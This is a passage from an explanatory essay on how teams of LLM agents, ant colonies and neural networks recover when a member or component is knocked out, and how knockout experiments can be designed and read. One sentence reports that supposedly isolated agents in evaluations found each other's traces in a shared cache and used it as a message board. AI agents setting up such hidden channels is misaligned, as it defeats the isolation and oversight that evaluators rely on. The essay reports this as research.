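The scoring method adds to the difficulty. All four groups are scored against one shared baseline, derived from their typical results, so that they can be compared fairly. A group that harvests cautiously will therefore score well even if it doesn't react to the losses at all. Comparing each group with its own behaviour in an undisturbed run would separate caution from reaction to the losses, but it would no longer rank the groups on a common scale.

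## What can restore a team's output, and how far does the comparison with a network hold?

A team of agents can keep or regain its output for at least six reasons. Some have counterparts inside a network, though the match is often loose.

| What restores the team's output | Nearest counterpart in a network |
|---|---|
| A vote has more support than it needs | Slack in one token's lead over another |
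| A critic stops objecting because its target is gone | Anti-erasure |
| A task stays visibly undone until another agent picks it up | Iterative inference |
| Copies of one model can fill any role | Backup heads, loosely |
| A coordinator reassigns the work | None |
| Failover code replaces the lost agent | None |

One team can recover through several of these at once.

### Votes with support to spare

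A vote can have the same outcome after losing some members, even if the others do nothing differently. If 15 models vote 10 to 5, any four can leave without changing the outcome. Similarly, "Mary" can lose part of its lead over "John" in GPT-2 small and still rank higher.

Voting also resembles normalisation, which usually scales up what remains after an ablation. An answer's share of the vote is its number of votes divided by the total. If four of five agents choose answer A, it has 80% of the vote. If one of those four is removed, A still has 75%, because each remaining agent's share has grown from 20% to 25%. The same happens in any system that averages its agents' scores.

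Slack can preserve a team's wrong answers as well as its right ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and also scored their majority answer. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A wrong majority like this could lose several members and still win the vote, so an answer that stays the same after a knockout is little evidence that the answer is correct.

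### Tasks that stay undone

Under the iterative inference hypothesis, ablating a head that would have copied a name does not remove the signal that a name is needed, and a later head acts on that signal. The equivalent in a team is unfinished work that the remaining agents can see, as in the household simulation by Zhao and colleagues.

Colonies of the ant genus *Pheidole* provide a well-studied example. They have small workers, called minors, which do most of the work, and larger, much less active ones, called majors. There are usually 3 to 20 minors for each major. In experiments reported in 1984, the biologist Edward O. Wilson lowered this ratio to less than one minor per major in three species. Within an hour, the majors were performing 1.4 to 4.5 times as many kinds of act, and their rate of activity had risen 15- to 30-fold. They made up for at least 75% of the missing minors' activity,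 the queen continued to lay eggs, and the colony raised larvae to adulthood. When Wilson restored the original ratio, the majors returned to their old behaviour about as quickly.

Part of the growth in repertoire may come from how observers count acts, because an ant that does 20 times as much gives them more chances to record its rare acts. This counting effect doesn't apply to the rise in activity.

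A simple rule can produce such a recovery. Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg, in *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, give the probability that a worker takes up a task as:

P = s² / (s² + θ²)

Here s is the strength of the task's stimulus, such as signals from hungry larvae, and θ is the worker's threshold. The table compares a responsive worker with a less responsive one.

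| Stimulus s | Worker with θ = 1 | Worker with θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 4% |
| 5 | 96% | 50% |
| 10 | 99% | 80% |

If too few workers do the task, the stimulus grows. Suppose P is the share of time a worker spends on the task, and the stimulus stays level when P averages one third across the colony. In a colony with ten minors (θ = 1) for every major (θ = 5), the stimulus settles at about 0.76. Minors then spend 36% of their time on the task and majors about 2%. If an experimenter removes all the minors, the stimulus climbs to about 3.5. The majors then spend a third of their time on the task, 15 times as much as before, although their rule for responding to the stimulus hasn't changed.

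The thresholds in this example are invented, so its agreement with Wilson's figures isn't evidence for the model. However, Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg (1998) report that a version with fixed thresholds can account for his observations.

In this model, a major only has to respond to the stimulus it encounters, much like a counterweight in a network. No ant needs to represent what the colony needs, or even register that the minors are gone.

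The model probably doesn't fully explain how real ants divide their work. Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021), in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, argue that differences in threshold aren't enough to explain who does what. The model still shows that a group can recover without any member monitoring the whole.

Some software teams work in a similar way. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes running 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on shared code, without a coordinating agent. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file called a lock, and usually chose what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. Failing tests served as the stimulus. If an agent died, the test it was working on would keep failing, so another agent could take over without knowing what had happened.

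The lock could prevent this, though, because it would still mark the task as taken. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had this problem in its experiments when some agents failed while holding locks. Agents also waited so long for locks that twenty of them achieved only as much as two or three.

Cursor then tried a system without locks, but no agent took responsibility for the hard problems, and the agents made small, safe changes instead. In the ant model, the stimulus grows while a need goes unmet, until even workers with high thresholds respond. A hard programming task doesn't become more pressing by itself, so making it visible to every agent may not be enough to get one to take it on.

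### Objections that disappear

In a team, anti-erasure would involve a critic. Suppose an analyst agent recommends buying a share, and a risk agent argues against whatever the analyst recommends. If an experimenter removes the analyst, the risk agent has nothing to oppose. The team's decision then changes less than we would expect from the analyst's arguments, even though no other agent has taken over the analysis.

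No published knockout seems to isolate this effect in language-model agents. One condition for it does exist in current teams, where critics sometimes object to usable work. Lee and colleagues found that C+I, the system with an inspector and a challenger, flagged messages as faulty even when enough of their meaning had survived the corruption. Removing the agent that sends such messages would also remove the objections to them.

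The clearest example of released opposition in a group comes from ants. Wilson (1985), in *Between-caste aversion as a basis for division of labor*, recorded encounters between workers in small colonies of *Pheidole pubiventris*, one of the three species in his earlier experiments. In colonies where a quarter of the workers were majors, majors that touched minors near the brood turned away in 35 of 42 encounters, compared with 3 of 55 elsewhere in the nest. Minors rarely turned away from majors anywhere.

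The minors were therefore keeping the majors away from the larvae. In colonies with no minors, majors that met near the brood turned away in only 16 of 163 encounters. After the minors are lost, the majors pay more attention to the brood, and Wilson attributes much of their extra activity to this.

The same recovery can therefore have two causes. The majors may respond to a stronger stimulus from neglected larvae, and they also lose their reason to stay away. An observer who recorded only whether the larvae survived couldn't tell these causes apart.

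The comparison with anti-erasure isn't exact, because the majors stop opposing something and also start doing useful work that the minors' presence had prevented. This makes them more like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small.

### Copies, coordinators and failover

Copies of one model can replace each other more fully than attention heads can. Each head has its own weights, so a backup name mover can copy names only because training gave it that ability. Two agents that run the same model differ only in their instructions, tools and memory, and new instructions can turn a planner into an executor. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding tool, describes teams of separate Claude instances that coordinate through messages and a shared task list.

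*Waggle* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains one decision policy for all agents. Each agent sees only its own information about the task and short records from its neighbours. It receives no name, role or list of members. In a test where 64 agents each held part of the information, the team succeeded 58.2% of the time, compared with about 15% for simpler methods of coordination. The same policy also worked for teams of 16 and 32.

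Such a team should be easier to repair than a team of specialists because any agent can take another's place. Its records also expire, so a lost agent's claims would eventually disappear, unlike an abandoned lock. Still, working well at several team sizes is an easier test than coping with the loss of members partway through a task.

Interchangeable agents can also fail to coordinate. Zou and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic system, identical agents in equivalent positions will keep making equivalent choices until something sets them apart, such as chance or different information. Until then, no single agent can take on a job that needs only one.

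Carlini's team of agents ran into this problem in practice. The agents worked well in parallel while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. But compiling the Linux kernel was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 agents no longer helped. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel and the team's own compiler for the rest. Different agents could then look for bugs in different files.

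In the ant model, whether each worker responds is partly up to chance, so identical workers don't all respond at once. If 100 identical workers have a threshold of 5 and the stimulus is 1, about four respond and the others carry on as before.

A coordinator can also divide the work, or reassign it when an agent disappears. When researchers removed specialists from *PublicAgent*, the orchestrator did the missing work itself. Cursor eventually adopted separate planners and workers. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes agents that run on a schedule and keep no memory between runs except a shared task board, which a manager agent uses to assign tasks. If a run fails, its task should still be on the board for the manager to reassign.

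A transformer has no comparable coordinator. During a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a later head's failure can't cause an earlier head to redirect information elsewhere. Some heads in GPT-2 small do steer the name movers' attention, but they run before the name movers produce any output.

Failover code restores a team's output by following a rule its designers wrote. The rule can work only if the system recognises the failure, which is evidently harder when an agent works badly than when it stops. Lee and colleagues found that, on desktop programs, MA-Mesh identified all the terminated agents, but only 84% of those with corrupted instructions and 82% of those with corrupted messages.

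### Substitutes that share their errors

Agents that run the same model are close substitutes, but they are also likely to make the same mistakes. Different models can share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong, and two Llama models from 2024 chose the same wrong answer on 97% of them. One of the two also handles images and is based on a language model closely related to the other.

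Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. One model from Google and another from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although there is no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors. Replacing a team's members with more accurate models may therefore reduce mistakes but make the remaining ones more alike.

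*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found some overlap in the errors of GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. There were six questions that all four models got wrong. Each model tended to repeat its answer when asked again, so the shared wrong answers weren't isolated slips. The sample is small, however, and one comparison, with only 12 shared wrong answers, was not statistically significant.

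How often two models agree when both are wrong doesn't measure how often they fail together. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, but they share only five of those mistakes and give the same wrong answer to all five. Their agreement when both are wrong is 100%, yet each could still correct 15 of the other's 20 mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. In this example, the result is 5 out of 35, or 14%.

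Shared errors also change the result of a knockout. In the earlier vote among five agents, each right 70% of the time, removing two lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points. If all the agents instead give the same answer on a random half of the questions, and their errors are independent on the other half, the vote is right 76.8% of the time with five agents and 74.2% with three. The knockout lowers accuracy by only about half as much as before, but the full team is also less accurate. A small loss can therefore mean that the removed agents added little to what the others already provided.

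### How agents differ from attention heads

Self-repair in a network happens within a single pass, with fixed weights. If researchers undo the ablation and run the same text again under the same conditions, they get the original output back. Agents act over time and may keep notes or a record of the conversation, so a knockout can still affect the team after the missing agent returns.

Theraulaz and colleagues show how this could happen in ants. In their model, a worker's threshold for a task falls while it does the task and rises while it doesn't. They simulated a colony of 100 workers with two tasks, removed the 50 specialists in one task and later put them back. When the specialists were gone for more than about 1,700 time units, the remaining workers began to take over the task. When they were gone for more than about 3,700, the remaining workers tended to keep doing it even after the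 original specialists returned.

These figures come from a simulation, but agents with memory could behave similarly. If a programmer agent takes over testing and records this as part of its job, it may keep testing after the tester returns. The team could then produce the same output as before with a different division of labour. What a team does without an agent can therefore depend on whether the others have just lost that agent or have worked without it for some time.

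Agents can also notice that another agent is missing. They may see that a reply is overdue, find an error message, or hear about the failure from a colleague or a user. When researchers ablate a head in a transformer, later components receive a different input but no separate signal that the head was removed. Agents may also discover other agents that nobody told them about. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, supposedly isolated agents in OpenAI's evaluations noticed each other's traces in a shared cache and began using it as a message board.

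A team's output may recover whether or not the remaining agents notice that one is missing. An agent may find and fix a failing test without knowing about the loss, or it may respond to the absence by writing, "The tester hasn't replied, so I'll run the tests myself." A component in a network can also be sensitive to a missing signal, but it can't ask whether the sender has failed or wait for confirmation.

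Contributions also combine differently, since attention heads' outputs add up but agents' messages generally don't. An agent may ignore a message, copy it or abandon its whole plan because of one sentence. If a planner's message shapes code that another agent writes, the planner's contribution isn't a separate part of the final program. Votes and averaged scores are exceptions, because each agent's contribution stays separate until the last step.

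A missing message can also stop a team's program, as may have happened in LLM-Debate, whereas a network keeps running after an ablation. Communication therefore gives a team both ways to recover and ways to fail that a network lacks.

### Which lessons carry over

In a team, as in a network, a small drop in performance after a part is removed doesn't show that the part did little. Either can recover without a part held in reserve or one that detects the loss.

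The effect sizes measured in networks don't carry over to teams. The 70% recovery in Chinchilla 7B is no reason to expect a similar figure from a team, and the weaker recovery in larger Pythia models doesn't imply that larger teams recover less. Teams differ in who can see unfinished work, who can do it, and whether one agent's failure stops the others.

The evidence for fixed couplings in networks also can't show how a team recovers, because an agent's response to the same unfinished task can change with its memory, messages from other agents and its instructions about failures.

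## How can a knockout experiment be read when compensation is likely?

Only experiments on the team itself can show how it recovered, and a single knockout is rarely enough. Researchers who study neural networks have developed several tests that help distinguish the possible causes. The evidence for these tests comes from those networks, so applying them to agents is an extrapolation, and agents create problems that attention heads don't.

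### An invented team

In this invented example, three agents look for the file that causes a software fault. Agent A reads the code, agent B reads the error logs, and agent C reads user complaints. They exchange messages, then each agent scores every file. A simple program adds up the scores and names the file with the highest total.

| Condition | Success (% of tasks) |
|---|---|
| Intact team | 80 |
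| A removed, B and C replayed from the intact run | 50 |
| A removed, B and C free to respond | 74 |
| A removed, B replayed, C free to respond | 55 |
| B removed, A and C free to respond | 79 |
| A and B removed, C free to respond | 45 |

An ordinary knockout of A would show only that success falls from 80 to 74, which suggests that A is worth 6 points. In the replayed run, the experimenter gives the program the scores that B and C produced when A was present, but leaves out A's. Success falls to 50, so A's own scores were worth 30 points. When B and C are free to respond, the team gets 74 − 50 = 24 of those points back.

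This comparison works like the one between total and direct effects in a network, and the 24 points are also a net figure. Without A's findings, B and C may do their own work worse, and any such harm is already subtracted from the 24.

Replay gives a useful baseline here because a fixed program combines the scores. In a chain, A's findings might reach the output only through B. Replaying B would then reproduce the original output whatever happened to A, so success would stay at 80.

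Replayed messages may also make no sense without A. For example, B's recorded message might include "I agree with A about the parser", although A has sent nothing. An agent that reads this could work out what A had found, which would make the baseline too high, or become confused, which would make it too low. Replayed actions have a similar problem if, for example, B tries to open a file that A would have created.

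An alternative is to let B and C work live but restrict them to their usual tools and tasks. Their messages then fit the situation, but they can still adapt within their roles. Comparing this team with the unrestricted one would therefore show only how much of the recovery depends on agents going beyond those roles.

The replay software also needs testing. Before holding normalisation fixed in their ablation runs, Gong and colleagues replayed the recorded values in an otherwise intact model and confirmed that it reproduced the original logits to within 0.001. The experimenter can test the team's replay in the same way, by replaying all three agents, including A, and checking that the program names the same files as before.

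### Removing two parts together

Removing B lowers the score by 1 point when A is present, but by 74 − 45 = 29 points when A is missing. This 28-point difference is what we would expect if B is a backup for A. Someone who removed only one agent at a time would have concluded that B hardly matters.

Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues developed, makes this comparison for attention heads. The experimenter chooses a primary set S, such as the three name movers in GPT-2 small. For every other head u, the method measures how much ablating u changes the logits, first in the intact model and then with S already ablated:

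growth of u = size(z_S − z_S+u) − size(z₀ − z_u)

Here z₀ is the logits of the intact model, and the other subscripts name the ablated heads. The method measures the size of a change by its variance across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model, and then averages over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts as no change, and changes to likely tokens count most.

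Gong and colleagues use a toy model to prove that measurements on the intact network can miss a backup. Its output is:

output = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

The primary component sets q to 1 when it works, and q is 0 when that component is gone. The backup's activation is b, normally 1, and w is the contribution that either the primary or the backup can supply. A third component, n, has the same activation as the backup but no influence on the output.

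While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b, so neither ablating the backup nor slightly changing b affects the output. Any score based only on a component's activation, the output's sensitivity to it and the effect of ablating it alone must therefore rate the backup and n equally. When q is 0, the bracket equals b, so the backup supplies all of w and ablating it removes w from the output. Real backups are rarely completely dormant, so such scores may still detect some of them.

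In GPT-2 small, the growth score ranked the eight known backups above other heads with an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. The best of the tested importance scores from the intact model reached 0.665. Scoring each head only by its effect after the name movers were removed, without subtracting its effect in the intact model, gave 0.758. Measuring the effect both before and after the removal is therefore useful, because a head can have a large effect in either state without being a backup.

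A list with a high AUC can still have false positives near the top. Only four of the eight known backups were among the top eight of 141 candidates. The labels could also favour the method, because Wang and colleagues had identified these backups by ablating the name movers.

To check this, Gong and colleagues assembled a second set of five likely backups without removing anything. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. The growth score found these with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for ablating heads one at a time, so its success doesn't depend on how the original labels arose.

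An experimenter who knows what the lost part does can also find backups without ablating anything. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence picked out the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.96. In a team of agents, the experimenter could start by checking which agents have the tools, access and instructions to do A's job.

The joint losses in GPT-2 small resemble those of the invented team. Ablating the three name movers alone or the eight backups alone reduces the lead of "Mary" by about 0.3 logits. Ablating all eleven heads together reduces it by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of their individual losses (0.67). For random sets of eleven heads, the joint loss is close to the sum of the individual losses.

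The growth score is a much weaker guide outside this example. Gong and colleagues tested it on twelve combinations of prompts and primary sets, covering four kinds of head. In each, they ablated the primary set, froze every other head in turn at the output it had before the ablation, and measured how much repair was lost. The rank correlation between growth and this loss was positive in eleven of the twelve cases but averaged only 0.123. By kind of head, it ranged from 0.03 for heads that detect repeated words to 0.20 for name movers. A head with high growth is worth testing, but high growth doesn't establish that the head carries the repair.

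Joint removal is practical if the experimenter has a particular agent, A, in mind. Testing every combination of ten agents would take 1,024 conditions, but testing A with each of the other nine takes 20: the intact team, the team without A, nine teams missing one other agent, and nine missing both A and one other agent.

### What an interaction shows

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show how to split the loss from a joint ablation:

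joint loss = loss from A alone + loss from B alone + interaction

For the invented team, this is 35 = 6 + 1 + 28. The interaction is the change in either part's effect once the other is gone. It is positive when two parts can stand in for each other, and negative when each needs the other to be useful.

GPT-2 small contains clear examples of negative interactions. Some heads steer the name movers away from "John", using information from earlier heads about which name occurs twice. In all 36 pairs of a steering head and an earlier head, ablating one made the other less important. We expect the same in a team that works as a chain, where losing the agent that carries out the plan does little further harm if the planner is already gone.

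Interactions also differ among the heads labeled "backup". Of the four known backups that closely resemble name movers, three had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, with an interaction of at most 0.02 logits. Another backup's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 logits, and another went from lowering the lead by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. A component can therefore do a similar job to the lost one without compensating for its loss.

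Removing more parts can even do less damage. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads with a known role in the name task, the lead fell by 4.75 logits, but when they ablated all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the lead by 1.44 logits when the 26 are working but lower it by 1.08 when they are ablated. Similarly, an agent that helps when A is present could mislead the team once A is removed, so its effect in a damaged team is a poor measure of its usual value.

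A positive interaction doesn't prove compensation, because slack can produce one too. Suppose two agents search for a fault independently, and neither changes what it does when the other is removed. Each finds the fault in 80% of tasks, and the team succeeds if either does, so together they succeed in 96%. Removing one agent lowers the success rate by 16 points, but removing both lowers it by 96, three times the sum of the separate losses.

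*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of redundancy as an OR gate, which produces its output if at least one of its inputs is present. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, and an ADDER sums them. The table shows how a gate with two equal inputs responds when an experimenter removes one input from the intact network, or restores one after removing both.

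| Gate | One input removed | One input restored |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Output disappears | Nothing returns |
| OR | Nothing changes | Output returns |
| ADDER | Half the output disappears | Half the output returns |

Removing inputs one at a time misses the redundancy in an OR gate. A search that discards every unnecessary part may drop one of the two inputs, which makes the other essential. The order of the search then determines which input looks important. Chen and colleagues show that restoring inputs can identify a complete OR gate but not a complete AND gate, so they combine removal and restoration.

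Removal and restoration can give very different results in a real network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing one of the name movers from GPT-2 small lowered the lead by only 0.29 logits. They then gave the model a sentence with three unrelated names and restored only that head's output from the original sentence, which raised the lead by 2.58 logits. By contrast, removing the heads that detect the repeated name did harm, but restoring one alone had almost no effect because it depends on the others.

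The invented team's results can also be read in both directions. With A and B both missing, success is 45. Bringing back only A raises it by 34 points, and bringing back only B raises it by 29. Removing A from the intact team lowers success by 6 points, and removing B lowers it by 1. In a larger team, though, a restoration test may start with so few agents that the system can't run.

### Freezing the suspected backup

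Freezing a part at its intact output can separate compensation from slack, because the part still makes its ordinary contribution but can't respond to the ablation. After ablating the name movers, Gong and colleagues froze the eight known backup heads this way, then did the same with groups of eight heads chosen in other ways.

| Frozen heads | Further loss (logits) | Known backups in the group |
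|---|---|---|
| The known backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| Highest growth scores | 0.90 | 4 |
| Activity most similar to the name movers' | 1.97 | 3 |
| Highest scores from the best intact-model method | 1.36 | 0 |
| Random heads | 0.27 | 0.25 on average |

A large loss shows that the frozen heads' response matters, but not that these heads are the main backups. Freezing the group with no known backups caused more than twice the loss of freezing the group that contained all eight. One possible reason is that freezing also prevents heads from reducing their suppression after the knockout. A head that normally lowers the score of "Mary" keeps lowering it when its output is frozen, even though the name movers are gone. Similarly, freezing a critic in a team would preserve its objections to an agent that no longer takes part.

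In the invented team, replaying B's messages and scores while C responds freely lowers success from 74 to 55. This removes 19 of the 24 recovered points, so most of the recovery depends on B changing its behavior. For example, B might now read the code as well as the error messages, which would be visible in its logs.

The remaining 5 points come from C's response while B is frozen. The split of 19 and 5 points may depend on which agent is frozen. If the experimenter froze C instead, success might hardly fall because B could compensate. Freezing each agent separately, and then both together, would show how far their responses overlap.

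Removing B lowers success to 45, which is 10 points lower than freezing it. Without A, B therefore contributes 29 points, of which 19 come from its changed behaviour and about 10 from the work it was already doing. That work added only 1 point while A was there, so the team now depends more on B's reading of the logs, even where B reads them exactly as before.

Freezing an agent has some of the same problems as replaying a whole team. B's recorded messages may reveal what A had found, which would keep the success rate too high and make B's response look less important than it is. The recording may also run out. If the team finished in ten rounds with A but needs fifteen without it, there is nothing to replay for the last five.

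It therefore helps to freeze B in the intact team too. With A present and B replayed, success should stay near 80. If it dropped to 76, the replay itself would be lowering success, and part of the 19-point loss might be unrelated to compensation.

### Comparing with equal damage

A backup might respond to the loss of a particular part or to any disturbance of similar severity. In GPT-2 small, ablating other sets of three heads did equal damage but gave an AUC of only about 0.40 for the known backups. Ablating heads that help the name movers find the right name gave 0.69, although this did far more damage. The backups therefore respond fairly specifically to the loss of the name movers.

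An equivalent test on the invented team would disrupt the work another way and check whether B again starts reading the code. If it does, B is probably a general troubleshooter rather than a specific backup for A. But the experimenter has to decide what "equal damage" means. Removing A lowers the team's score by 30 points before the team recovers and by 6 points after. A disturbance that lowers the score by 6 points with no recovery may be much milder than losing A, so it would be better to match the losses measured with the other agents replayed.

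Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested whether the damage from an ablation depends on what the component was doing. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process an image as a sequence. Kousar and Zia replaced each block's output with its average. As a control, they shuffled the numbers in the change that the ablation would have made and added the result, a disturbance of the same size, to the original output.

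In the smallest model, ablating one attention block lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, more than ablating any other block, so it would normally count as the most important. But the shuffled disturbances, which left the block's output in place, lowered accuracy by 1.29 points on average. The network is evidently sensitive to any disturbance at that position. In DeiT-Small, an image classifier without Mamba blocks, some ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their controls did, so the method can detect when a block's content matters.

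Ablating all six attention blocks together caused a loss of 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the separate losses. When Kousar and Zia disturbed the same six blocks without removing their content, the joint loss was still 2.5 times the sum. This control applied the same shuffle to neighbouring blocks so that their disturbances could reinforce each other, as they do in a real ablation. Much of the damage from removing the whole group therefore depended on its content, but disturbing several blocks at once also had an effect of its own.

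That effect explained most of the excess for pairs of blocks. Kousar and Zia examined the four pairs whose joint loss most exceeded the sum of their separate losses, and only one had a clearly larger loss than its control. The ratio of 1.9 in GPT-2 small is stronger evidence for backups because random sets of heads showed almost no excess. In the invented team, the experimenter should likewise check whether removing A and C, or B and C, also causes a loss far larger than the sum of the separate losses.

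A close copy of the shuffled control is possible in the invented team because its agents give numerical scores. Removing A takes points away from the files A suspected. The control would keep A's scores but take the same number of points away from other files chosen at random. Written messages have no comparable measure of how large a change is, since changing one word can matter more than deleting a page.

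A single control run can be misleading. In Swin-T, another image classifier, with one shuffle, ablating the first block appeared to do 1.65 points more damage than an equal disturbance. Over ten shuffles, the average difference was 0.32 points.

### Removing a part by degrees

Removing a part in steps can show whether the other parts respond gradually or switch on at some point. Ahmad and colleagues did this with individual neurons, and Gong and colleagues with the name movers. Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' outputs by a quarter at a time and measured how much more of the lead the model lost at each step when they also ablated a backup head. The average extra loss rose from 0.047 logits in the intact model to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

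The backups' importance thus grew by almost the same amount at every step, with no sign of a threshold. This fits the gradual couplings that Ahmad and colleagues describe, but averaging could again hide sudden changes in individual cases.

Experiments on agents can easily produce a gradual response by accident. If the experimenter removes A from half of the tasks, average success will be about 77, halfway between 80 and 74. This happens whether B adjusts smoothly or takes over all at once, because the experiment only mixes intact and damaged runs. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to weaken A within each task, for example by letting it read only three quarters, half or a quarter of the code.

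B's behaviour is the response to look at, since the final score may hardly change. B might read a few more files each time A covers fewer, or it might stick to the logs until A misses an important file and then read everything. Even a sudden change wouldn't show that B had understood what was wrong, because a timeout rule that the designers wrote would produce the same pattern.

Different ways of weakening agent A can't be placed on a single scale, because the team could cope well with one and badly with another even if both reduce A's own accuracy by the same amount. For example, dropping some of A's messages leaves gaps that other agents can notice, while giving A a weaker model may replace those gaps with confident mistakes.

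### What to put in the agent's place

Gong and colleagues tried zeros, averages, outputs from other prompts and random values with a realistic spread as substitutes. The choice had little effect on which backups they found, and the AUC stayed between 0.941 and 0.974.

The choice of replacement output can affect how much damage an ablation does. For seven of the twelve blocks in the smallest MambaVision model, replacing the block's output with its output for another image did significantly more damage than replacing it with the average. It did significantly less damage for none of the blocks. Kousar and Zia point out that using another image's output is a larger change, because it removes one image's content and adds another's.

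The choice of replacement output also determines which dependencies a test can reveal. Vaidyanathan and colleagues usually took replacement outputs from sentences with three different names. These sentences contain no repeated name, so swapping in the outputs of heads that detect one removes useful information. If the replacement sentence only exchanges "Mary" and "John", one name still occurs twice. Some of the same heads then look unimportant because their outputs barely change.

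For an agent, the main options are silence, a generic message or a message from another task.

| Substitute for A | What it tests | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Recovery from a visible absence | The team may stall, or a failover rule may replace A |
| Generic message, such as "Nothing to report" | Recovery without A's information | Others may conclude that the code is fine |
| A's message from another task | Recovery from plausible but irrelevant information | Others may follow a false lead |

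None of these is neutral. "Nothing to report" is a false claim if the code contains a fault, which is the spoofing problem that Li and Janson describe in networks. "A is unavailable for this task" would be true, but it would prompt the others to look for a replacement.

Comparing substitutes for A's message can help explain a recovery. If the team recovers after silence but not after "Nothing to report", the other agents probably need a sign that A is missing. If it recovers equally well in both cases, they may be responding to the unfinished work. A substitute message taken from another task should come from one with a different answer. Otherwise it may be right by chance, particularly if a few files cause most faults, and the knockout may remove very little.

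### Repeated runs, effort and time

Repeating an ablation in a single model under the same conditions normally gives the same logits. But a team of agents will rarely get the same score twice, even with no agent removed, because the agents' text is often randomly sampled and their tools may behave differently from run to run.

With 100 independent tasks in each condition, the difference between 80% and 74% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6 to 18 points, so the experiment couldn't show whether removing A did any harm. With 1,000 tasks per condition, the interval narrows to about 2 to 10 points. The 28-point interaction between A and B is easier to establish, even though it combines four uncertain scores. With 100 tasks per condition, its interval is about 11 to 45 points.

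Using the same tasks in every condition usually makes the comparison more precise. But running 100 tasks ten times each isn't equivalent to running 1,000 different tasks, because the results may depend on peculiarities of those 100. Replay also needs several recordings, since each captures only one way B and C might have behaved.

Selecting tasks by their results can also exaggerate the effect of a knockout. Researchers who study networks often keep only the prompts that the intact model gets right. If an experimenter selects a team's tasks this way, some will be lucky successes, and the intact team would fail some of those on a second attempt, so the score would drop even with no agent removed. Running the intact team again on the selected tasks shows how much of the drop comes from the selection.

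Success rates also don't show how much extra work or time the recovery took. The network-analysis team with a weaker executor, for example, kept its score only by generating far more code. In the invented team, B might take twice as long because it now reads both the logs and the code. A score of 74 would be of little use if the team had to answer before B could finish.

If the three agents share a limit on tokens or computing time, removing A also leaves more for B and C, and part of the recovery may come from these extra resources. Running the team without A, first under the full limit and then with A's share subtracted, would show how much of the recovery depends on them.

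For each run, the experimenter should therefore record every agent's messages, tool calls, retries, token use and time. These logs can support or undermine the other tests. If B opens code files in 2% of tasks with A and 60% without A, this fits the freezing result. If B behaves the same in both conditions, something may be wrong with the freezing test. Extra activity doesn't prove compensation, though, because B could read a lot of code without finding anything useful.

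If B keeps notes from earlier knockouts, it may begin the next run already prepared to do A's job. The experimenter can clear B's memory before each run to measure the immediate response to a loss. To study longer-term adaptation, the experimenter can keep the memory and record how many runs the team has already completed without A.

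## Does recovery show that the group pursues a goal?

A team that loses a member and still finishes its job seems to be pursuing that job as a goal, and there is a serious argument that it is. Goal-directed things, from migrating animals to homing torpedoes, tend to reach the same end from different starting points and despite disturbances. A knockout is a disturbance, so a team that still reaches its usual result behaves as a goal-directed thing would. Whether this argument works depends on what "goal-directed" means, and the main definitions differ.

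### Reaching the same end despite disturbance

From the 1950s onwards, Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel described goal-directedness by its outward signs, which an observer can check without knowing anything about minds. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) adopts two of these signs from Nagel:

- Persistence is the tendency of something on a particular trajectory to return to it after a disturbance that might have knocked it off course.
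- Plasticity is the tendency to find that trajectory from a variety of starting points.

McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, explains both signs, persistence and plasticity, by the surroundings of the thing that moves. A larger field envelops the thing and partly directs it, but leaves it partly free to wander. For example, a torpedo that homes in on a ship's noise can drift, but the sound is present wherever it goes and steers it back. McShea argues that both signs arise when freedom and direction are in balance.

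Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, gives a similar criterion for what he calls an optimizing system. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it along the way. One of his examples is a team of people building a house. If someone removes a few walls overnight, the builders replace them the next day. A satellite doesn't qualify, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

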